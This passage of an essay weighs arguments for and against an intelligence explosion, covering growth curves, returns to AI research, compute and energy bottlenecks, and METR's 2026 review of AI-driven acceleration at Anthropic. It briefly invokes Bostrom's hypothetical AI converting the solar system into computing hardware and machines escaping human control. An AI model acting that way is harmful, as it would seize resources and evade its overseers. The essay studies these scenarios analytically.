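A lead of 476 points is a large advantage, but repetition also magnifies much smaller ones. A player who wins 51 per cent of games would win a best-of-five match about 52 per cent of the time and a best-of-10,001 match about 98 per cent. This works only if there are many rounds, luck in one round is independent of luck in the next, and the stronger player keeps the advantage. A single war or election offers few rounds, and systems like the weather remain hard to predict however often one tries.

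The reconstruction also assumes that if each AI has only small effects, many AIs together will have only small effects too. But anyone with suitable hardware can copy AlphaZero, while a human Go champion takes at least 15 years to train. William Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, accepts Naam's case against a very sudden takeoff and strengthens it. If an AI tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself one after another, at 12 hours each, one round takes 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needs 10,000 computers will need only one after 20 years, or could run about 10,000 times as fast on 10,000 computers. By then there could be many such AIs, even if none had become any cleverer.

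Felten gave a sensible reply to a similar point about chess in the comments on Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). People could make almost unlimited copies of a near-perfect chess program, but this would change very little because hardly anybody needs that much chess. Copies of an AI that could do research would be much more valuable, provided many of them could work on different parts of the research at once.

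### What Gwern leaves standing

Gwern shows that complexity theory doesn't imply that AI will have only small consequences, but Naam and Felten were arguing about how fast machines would improve. Gwern calls Naam's talk of "escape velocity" a straw man, because Good and Vinge never said that intelligence had to increase forever. He compares the process to a runaway train, which doesn't have to keep accelerating to escape its operators' control. This is a reasonable defence of the view that machines will end up far more intelligent than people, but improvement at a steady rate would not be an intelligence explosion.

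A stronger objection than the one Gwern imagines would rest on measurements of AI progress instead of claims about difficult complexity classes. If each improvement in AI had so far taken more computing power and more researchers than the last, it wouldn't matter whether the general problem was in NP. Gwern's reply about resources still applies, since an AI might get thousands or millions of times more computing power. But somebody has to build and pay for that computing power, and how fast they can do so then limits the speed of any explosion. Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to show where AI's limits lie needs a much more detailed analysis that connects resources to performance and performance to results in the world.

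### Hard problems in 2026

Finding proofs is one of the tasks that Gwern's reconstruction lists as difficult, but this difficulty held AI back for less time than people expected. Alpöge and Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis in about six weeks, whereas an AI given the same problem in Bostrom's book turns the whole solar system into computing hardware. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. After AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of the year.

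None of this contradicts complexity theory. Its theorems describe how difficulty grows across an infinite family of problems, so they don't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a single problem with a fixed answer. For the same reason, they are a poor guide to which particular problems a machine will solve. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skill behind the proof is of little use outside mathematics and coding, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

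Three days after the Riemann proof, AI systems also proved a major theorem about computational hardness. For a two-by-two table of numbers with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. Both extend to larger tables, and for a 13-by-13 table each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. A standard shortcut gives that determinant in about 1,400 arithmetic steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a statement known as VP ≠ VNP. In 2021 three computer scientists proved a much more limited result, for calculations that alternate additions and multiplications in restricted patterns. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022) called that result a small step.

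RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic released a proof of the full conjecture on 23 November 2026, and that OpenAI released a different one about six hours later. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, an internal research version of Claude discovered Anthropic's proof. It shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate permanents in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the table. Neither Claude nor any more intelligent successor can get round this theorem. But it applies only to exact calculation with those operations. For tables without negative numbers, Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda had already found an efficient way to approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy.

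The proofs don't settle P versus NP, which was still open in early December. Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks it will probably take new approaches, RBC-Ukraine reports. If somebody proves it, the limit would apply to every ordinary computer and, very probably, to human brains. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson explains that this wouldn't protect us from machines, because they would only need imperfect shortcuts that were better than ours, not an efficient way to solve every problem in NP.

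### Not omnipotent, or not much better than us?

A theorem about hardness shows that machines can't be omnipotent. A critic who argues that they can't be much better than people also needs to show how close people already are to the limit, and statements like VP ≠ VNP contain no information about people. Gwern illustrates this with a fable in which two worms, each with 302 neurons, debate whether a much more intelligent creature is possible. The sceptical worm argues that finding the way through a maze is exponentially difficult, so extra neurons would hardly be worth the food they need. He may be right about mazes, but it doesn't follow that 302 neurons are nearly as good as the 86 billion in a human brain.

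The distance to the limit varies greatly between problems. Chess has a definite ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten explains in *Singularity Skepticism 3* how to estimate it. If a player makes a mistake on 1 per cent of moves and a game lasts 50 moves, the player makes about one mistake every two games. If half the games contain no mistakes, the player should draw those against a perfect opponent and, at worst, lose the rest, scoring at least 25 per cent overall. Perfect play is therefore rated at most about 200 points above that player. Felten cites research suggesting that the ceiling is a rating of around 3,600, far above the best human. If that is right, a perfect player would score about 98 per cent against Carlsen at his peak.

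Other ceilings are close. On 24 November OpenAI published a proof about multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), which is most of the work in training and running AI models. As Root.cz explains, the number of steps in the fastest possible method grows as n^2.25, where n is the number of rows. The school method takes about n³ steps, and earlier research had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. For matrices with 10,000 rows, going from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of steps by a factor of about three. The time saved also depends on the speed of each step, and several earlier methods with excellent exponents were too slow for any matrix of practical size. But the proof does close off one route to self-improvement, since no future machine can find a method with a lower exponent.

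Nobody has proved a comparable limit for AI research as a whole. A machine that couldn't improve the exponent could still improve the chips, the training data, the network design or the choice of experiments, and researchers don't know how far any of these is from its limit. Felten expected the limits on designing machines to resemble those in chess, but he wrote that "we can't know for sure".

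## Does fast growth now tell us how far growth will go?

Nobody has proved where the limits of AI research lie, so both sides often argue from growth curves. People who expect an intelligence explosion extend the recent curve upwards, and sceptics answer that everything that grows fast eventually slows down. Vaclav Smil has spent much of his career collecting examples of such slowdowns.

### Smil's growth rates

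In a 2015 column, IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*, Smil complains that the success of microchips has given people unrealistic expectations of other technologies. The number of components on a chip came to double every 18 months, which he gives as 46 per cent a year. (That is the rate with continuous compounding. Somebody who counted once a year would find a rise of 59 per cent.) He then calculates the rates for technologies that people depend on for food, power and transport:

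| Quantity | Period | Average change a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components on a microchip | After 1975 | 46% | 18 months |
| US corn yields | Since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% | 46 years |
| Efficiency of indoor lighting | 1881 to 2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973 to 2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Energy needed to make a tonne of steel | 1950 to 2010 | −1.7% | 41 years to halve |

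His best example is the speed of travel between continents. It rose from 35 kilometres an hour for an ocean liner in 1900 to 885 for the Boeing 707 in 1958, growing 5.6 per cent a year, and has hardly changed since. Anyone extending that curve in 1958 would have expected airliners to fly at more than 20,000 kilometres an hour by 2015.

Most of the other examples are a poor guide to computing. A turbine can't turn more than 100 per cent of the heat it receives into electricity, so its efficiency could not have kept doubling every 18 months. The number of chips in the world has no such limit. Smil himself treats computing as the great exception to slow progress.

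Vaclav Smil's book *Growth* (2019) argues that machines, cities and economies, like microbes and trees, tend to grow along S-shaped curves. According to a review in New Left Review, Smil sees modern civilisation as something like a huge organism that feeds on fossil fuels, so the laws of thermodynamics ultimately limit its growth.

In about two pages on AI in *Invention and Innovation* (2023), Smil concluded that its progress "must be measured across decades and generations", and that machines had done well on some relatively easy tasks while most of intelligence remained well beyond them. *Innovation with grains of salt*, his 2024 essay for the Swiss bank Pictet, describes much of the talk about AI as "supernaïve hype". He mainly criticizes Kurzweil, who expects that between 2029 and 2035 people with healthy habits will reach a point where getting older no longer raises their yearly chance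 of dying. Smil also asks what AI will do within ten years to eliminate nuclear weapons, develop Africa's economy or end malnutrition. He doesn't expect language models to fundamentally change society, crime or politics.

Smil's evidence is about rates of improvement, energy and materials. He offers no theory of intelligence, and he doesn't argue that minds can't be ranked or that anything would stop a machine from becoming a better designer than a person. So his evidence counts heavily against Kurzweil's forecasts about medicine, but it counts against Good's argument only where self-improving machines would need things that improve slowly, such as power stations.

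Later progress has undermined the 2023 verdict. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that an AI system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which a group of proven forecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance in 2022. He adds that in 2026 AI found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software and, in November, resolved the Riemann hypothesis. These were not relatively easy tasks, and the change took about three years. Smil was right that much remained out of reach, since robots still failed at most household jobs, but he chose the wrong units for measuring progress.

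### Two curves that look the same

The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, which starts out looking exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give its equation as

dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L)

Here y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1, so growth is almost exponential. The curve is steepest when y reaches half of L, and then it flattens.

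Suppose that k is 50 per cent a year, that today's level is 1, and that we want to know whether the ceiling is 10 or 1,000:

| Level | Yearly growth rate if the ceiling is 10 | Yearly growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 50.0% |
| 1 (today) | 45.0% | 49.95% |
| 5 | 25.0% | 49.75% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 49.55% |

When the level was a tenth of today's, the two growth rates differed by half a percentage point. The rise from 0.1 to 1 would have taken 4.8 years under the low ceiling and 4.6 years under the high one. Measurements of AI are far too imprecise to detect a difference that small. Yet the level can rise only tenfold from today under the low ceiling, and a thousandfold under the high one. Even the curve with the high ceiling reaches its turning point in only 13.8 years, compared with 4.4 for the other.

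Sandberg and colleagues show that the problem can be worse, because some processes grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow. Even perfect data from before the slowdown would contain no information about the ceiling. In general, early data are good for estimating the growth rate k and bad for estimating the ceiling L, and the reverse is true after the turning point.

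So neither a believer who points to years of exponential growth nor a sceptic who points to the existence of a ceiling can infer from that whether the ceiling is near or far.

### Plateaus that didn't come

Sandberg and colleagues found that people who fit S-curves to incomplete data tend to mistakenly place the turning point close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have kept predicting an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed study predicted 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide in total, and by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. *Forecasting* (2020) explains that a fitted curve will flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Smil also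 rejects forecasts of peak oil because nobody knows what people will discover or how they will extract it, and the same reasoning applies to predictions that AI is about to level off.

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025 (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). They estimated that the turning point had come eight months earlier, on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the turning point. GPT-5, released two months after that date, had a horizon of about three hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly six hours at most.

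METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Lee points out that this was twice the figure for a model two months older. The estimate was too uncertain to settle the matter by itself, but the series that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed was still rising when it ended in May with Claude Mythos. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks the Pennsylvania forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", followed by forecasts that solar power was about to level off and that birth rates were about to stop falling.

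Ge and colleagues wrote that the data alone couldn't rule out either an exponential or an S-curve, and that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was. They also proposed a model in which an AI system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason at length. They estimated that growth along the first curve began to slow in November 2024 and that growth along the second would begin to slow in June 2026. They proved that when several S-curves are multiplied together and slow one after another, the product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last of them flattens. On this view, rapid progress continues only as long as researchers keep finding new methods.

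The aircraft speed record grew this way. Engineers replaced propellers with jets, and replaced each kind of jet as it neared its limit, until the record reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour and nobody wanted to pay for the next step. In METR's measurements of November 2026, some AI abilities were still growing exponentially, so no general plateau had appeared five months after the second turning point. That growth could be due to a new method or to a high ceiling, and the curve doesn't show which.

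### Infinite population in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. According to their equation, the world's population would become infinite on that day.

Alexander explains the reasoning in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019). The food supply limits how many people can live, and better technology increases the food supply. People invent the technology, and each person has some small chance of making a discovery, so twice as many people make twice as many discoveries. The population's growth rate is then proportional to the population itself:

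dN/dt = cN²

This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Alexander's simplified version, the population doubles in the first 1,000 years, again in the next 500, and again in the next 250, so an infinite number of doublings fits into 2,000 years. Bostrom's 18-month curve has the same shape.

Von Foerster's equation was close to 179 billion divided by the number of years remaining until late 2026. This gives 2.7 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion, but 26 billion for 2020, when there were 7.8 billion. It gives an infinite population for the final date in late 2026, when there were a little over 8 billion.

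The model failed because a population can't double arbitrarily fast, even with unlimited food, and because in the twentieth century couples began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He uses the case to show that advocates of an intelligence explosion need evidence that fast growth will last, as well as evidence that it is happening.

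His warning is a good one, because a curve that had fitted thousands of years of history stopped working almost as soon as it was published. But von Foerster's feedback loop broke because greater wealth no longer produced proportionately more people, and so proportionately more inventors, not because people ran out of discoveries to make. Alexander, who credits most of these ideas to Paul Christiano, notes that the world economy's doubling time had also been shrinking for millennia and stopped shrinking at about the same time. Tractors replaced farm workers, but they can't invent anything. If money could buy AI systems that did research, greater wealth would again produce more inventors and the acceleration could resume, at least until something else limited it.

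### Is there a reason to expect a ceiling near the human level?

The usual reply to the S-curve argument is that intelligence must have a ceiling somewhere, but there is no reason to think it is near the human level. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, Internet of Bugs, a critic of the people who make this reply, says their reason is that computers don't have to fit inside a skull or run on glucose. Signals in nerve fibres travel at about 120 metres a second at most, while signals in electronic circuits are more than a million times faster. The human brain is what evolution could fit in a skull, feed and grow, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were also the best possible arrangement for designing machines.

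A weaker version of the reply relies on the trend alone. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Alexander reasons that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point AI will pass human intelligence. This doesn't follow without a further premise, because the gains could keep shrinking and leave AI below the human level forever. Alexander also tells Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, that at each stage since 2019 Pinker has seemed to think it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent. That is a reason to distrust Pinker's sense of where the ceiling is, but it doesn't change where the ceiling is.

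The best reason to expect a ceiling near the human level is that language models learn from human writing. A perfect imitator would write no better than the people it imitated. If training involved only imitation, progress would look exponential until models came fairly close to the best human work, and then it should slow.

The prediction that AI will level off near the human level has already failed where a computer can check the answers, as AlphaGo Zero shows. It is more plausible where only people can tell good work from bad, such as in deciding which research questions are worth asking. A ceiling near the human level is therefore possible in some fields, but anyone who expects one has to name the field and explain what would cause the ceiling.

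### Who has to say where the ceiling is?

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By an extraordinary claim he means one with a low prior probability, the probability we should give it before looking at the specific evidence. Suppose we initially give a claim one chance in 1,000, then find evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The claim's probability rises to only about 9 per cent. Those who expect an intelligence explosion must therefore do more than show that it is physically possible or offer a few suggestive considerations in its favour.

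Alexander puts the burden on the sceptics. In Astral Codex Ten he writes that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of what will stop it or fall back on Lindy's law. This is a rule for predicting how long something will last when we know only its age. If a trend has already lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the present trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. At that point it had a 50 per cent chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two.

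Von Foerster's case shows how little Lindy's law helps once we know anything about the process. In 1960 the acceleration of population growth was at least 4,000 years old, so by Lindy's law it had about a 1 in 400 chance of ending within a decade, but it ended almost immediately. A demographer who had studied birth rates in rich countries could have made a much better forecast. Alexander accepts this in principle, since he says the best forecasts come from understanding the process behind a trend.

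Thorstad and Alexander are also disputing different claims. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will stay exponential or faster until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. That would take many successive doublings, and growth could slow at any of them, so he is right to ask for a lot of evidence. Alexander disputes the claim that growth will stop before AI reaches some particular level. If that level is a machine somewhat better at AI research than the best people, the sceptic has to claim that growth will stop in the narrow gap between the systems of late 2026 and those people. This too is a precise claim about an unknown quantity, and the general observation that all growth ends gives it almost no support.

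How demanding Thorstad's target is also depends on how fast it must be reached. He calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. He considers both rates too slow for an explosion. But if the calculation made sense for intelligence, the faster rate would still leave people far behind within the working life of most adults.

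### Atoms, money and electricity

Unlike a bare appeal to S-curves, Thorstad's argument from physical constraints gives a reason for growth to slow. His example is Moore's law. Engineers have packed transistors so densely that it is hard to supply them with energy without overheating the chip. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, and as they shrink further, quantum effects begin to interfere with them. Thorstad expects every route to better AI to run into similar limits eventually. Researchers may find ways round them, but he thinks growth will slow while they look.

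The size of an atom limits how many transistors fit on a chip, but a developer with enough money can keep adding computing power by buying more chips. The constraint then shifts to factories and electricity. In a 2026 talk, reported in Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*, Smil discussed common forecasts that AI data centres will need about 50 extra gigawatts in the United States by 2030, as much as 50 cities of a million people, and about 100 gigawatts worldwide. Supplying 50 gigawatts with small nuclear reactors of 50 megawatts each would take 1,000 of them, and none was operating commercially in the West at the time. Engineers can install gas turbines within months, but Smil doubts there is enough gas for growth on this scale. He also thinks that part of the forecast demand is hype and that computing will become more efficient, though nobody knows by how much.

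These are serious obstacles to a fast explosion, but much less serious as limits on how far intelligence can grow. The world generates about 3,400 gigawatts of electricity on average, so an extra 100 gigawatts would be an increase of about 3 per cent. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 100 gigawatts could power five billion brains. Chips may never approach that efficiency, but the brain shows that human-level thinking is physically possible on very little power. The energy supply limits how quickly companies can add machines, but it gives no reason to think that the machines will stop improving at about our level.

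The slowdown that Thorstad expects had not appeared by late 2026 either. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns so far, though Anthropic withheld METR's detailed analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version.

### Wrong about speed, right about direction?

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, defends what he calls responsible AI scepticism. In his essay of 22 November 2026, he doubts three predictions that many people who work on AI share: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. One of his reasons is close to Thorstad's. He argues that such drastic changes rarely happen, so we should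 start with a low expectation of them.

A responsible sceptic, in Williams's sense, accepts that AI has improved rapidly and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce. Williams admits that he knows of no decisive argument against the three predictions, so sceptics have to allow that these may come true. His main point is that the best sceptical arguments concern the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. They are reasons to expect slower self-improvement than believers do, a more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual effects.

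Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence and objects only to claims about what happens after that. Smil's examples of steel mills and power stations are reasons to expect delay. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is also about pace. Naam reports that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time, on real work inside the company, grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. Despite his scepticism, Williams told Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us* that he expects a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster.

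But agreement about direction doesn't settle how far growth will go. A curve that starts at 1 rises whether its ceiling is 2 or 1,000, and only the higher ceiling leads to anything like superintelligence. Williams treats this difference as one of scale, so a person can accept his conclusion and still think that machines will never be much better than people. Von Foerster was also right about the direction. His equation made an absurd prediction for 2026, but a government that had ignored it for that reason would have been unprepared for the population to grow by five billion, as it did.

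## Does AI research done by AI speed itself up?

When AI systems take over part of the work of improving AI, each improvement makes them better at finding the next one. But improvements tend to get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger, and economists can compare the two without a unit for measuring intelligence.

### Doublings of effort and doublings of efficiency

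The comparison uses *software efficiency*, the amount of useful work developers can get from a fixed set of chips. If a better training method lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an equally capable model, efficiency has doubled.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the research done on the problem so far. Suppose a field has used 1,000 researcher-years. If r is 2, another 1,000 will make its software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, they will make it only about 1.4 times as efficient, and doubling its current efficiency will take 3,000 researcher-years beyond the first 1,000.

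Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that research effort rises in step with efficiency. Each time efficiency doubles, the laboratory has twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The time it takes, compared with the previous doubling, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 2 this is 1.41/2, so each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last. At r = 0.5 it is 4/2, so each takes twice as long. At r = 1 the work and the workforce both double and the pace never changes, which makes 1 the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones go like this:

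| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 2 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If r stays above 1, the model reaches infinite efficiency in a finite time, like Bostrom's 18-month curve. The claim that r is at least 1 is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, but it concerns something people can count.

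The value of r could not stay above 1 forever, because every useful calculation takes some computing and efficiency therefore has a limit. As researchers approach that limit, r must fall towards zero. If r started at 1.2 and fell by 0.05 with each doubling, it would reach 1 after four doublings. Progress would have stopped accelerating by then at the latest, with software 16 times as efficient as at the start. It would then slow, much as growth does on the upper half of a logistic curve. So an r above 1 today implies acceleration, but how much depends on how many good ideas are left.

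### Do harder ideas mean a low r?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easily fooled, but later ones take hours or days to catch. He notes that American regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

His example closest to AI comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). They found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by putting far more labour and money into research.

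An 18-fold fall is compatible with a high r, though it sounds like evidence of a very low one. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If effort had already been growing at the same rate before 1971, cumulative effort also doubled about four times, which makes r about 5.

The two figures are compatible because research productivity here means the growth rate per unit of research. In the model above, it halves every time cumulative effort doubles, whether r is 5 or 0.5. Thorstad is right that ideas in most fields become harder to find, but an intelligence explosion is still possible as long as the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Transistors can't do research, so chipmakers had to pay for the growth in their research workforce themselves.

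Thorstad's figures for farming suggest a much lower r. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries' spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. If yields were growing by about 2 per cent a year, which is Smil's figure for American corn, r was somewhat below 1. This is a rough calculation, but it shows how much r can differ between fields, so we can't infer its value for AI software from chips or crops.

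Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, tried to estimate r at the point when AI takes over the research. They used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that the feedback would then compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

Their range covers every row of the table, from doublings that quickly get shorter to doublings that take longer each time. It also has to be based on progress that human researchers made while their computing power was growing fast. Some of the improvement that seems to come from good ideas may have come from bigger experiments, in which case r is lower than it appears.

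The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas have since fitted their own model. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. They also found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. As with semiconductors, this rising cost doesn't by itself put r below 1, but it does rule out the easiest way for an explosion to happen, which is for difficulty to stay constant.

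### One slow component

Thorstad's other objection bearing on r is that one slow component can limit a whole process. For example, AI might speed up nine-tenths of AI research but be unable to speed up the rest. If it does its share 10 times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3, times as fast. If it does its share 100 times as fast, the whole process becomes 9.2 times as fast. Even if it did its share infinitely fast, the whole process would become only 10 times as fast.

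Several things could make up the slow tenth. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating to acquire a collection of undigitised scientific papers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* considers training data. In mathematics, AI can make its own data by writing problems and keeping only those whose answers prove correct, but this is harder for work that a computer can't check.

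Experiments are the most general candidate for a limit on this speedup. In Luuk's model, a more intelligent researcher chooses better ideas to test but can't make the tests run faster. An ordinary researcher picks the best available idea a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. A researcher who always picks the best idea makes progress about nine times as fast if only one idea in 100 is good, but 1.8 times as fast if half are. In his simulations, this researcher needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, and 9.4 when they were digital and took a hundredth of the time.

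In the model, intelligence only helps in choosing from a given pool of ideas. Real researchers can also think of new ideas, or find a shorter test that teaches them the same thing, so the cap is less rigid than Luuk's formula suggests. The tenfold cap can rise too, because once everything else is fast, a laboratory has a strong reason to work on the slow tenth, and halving the time it takes would raise the cap to twentyfold. Even a laboratory stuck at a tenfold gain would make ten years of progress in one year.

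The main bottleneck for software is probably computing power. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the model assumes that the number of chips is fixed. A growing population of AI researchers can keep making progress if more thinking can replace some experiments, but if every idea needs its own experiment, they will spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. In their first model, the two were substitutes, so a laboratory with more of one could manage with less of the other. In their second, which assumed that experiments on the newest AI systems need more computing power as those systems grow, the two were complements, and extra researchers would soon achieve almost nothing without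 extra chips.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough to test new ideas. More efficient software eases the shortage of computing power by letting the same chips run more experiments of a given size, but this doesn't help if an idea has to work on the largest models before anyone can trust it. Data from four companies can't settle the question, and the answer may differ between, say, a new way of writing training code and a new network design.

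### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, headcount and how much the company used AI.

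METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

That interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

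A faster pace is evidence of feedback only if AI caused it. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, and the evidence about individual researchers is hard to turn into a number. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and an individual's speedup can differ from the company's. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, had started from firmer evidence that Anthropic's contributors were merging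 eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, progress could have less than doubled, because researchers still had to wait for their experiments.

People can also speed up AI progress without help from AI. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023. The cause seemed to be the new method behind reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

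Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are needed to calculate r. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

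According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, although one might suspect a company about to sell shares of exaggerating its progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

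### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to do so without people one day. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is today just to sustain itself.

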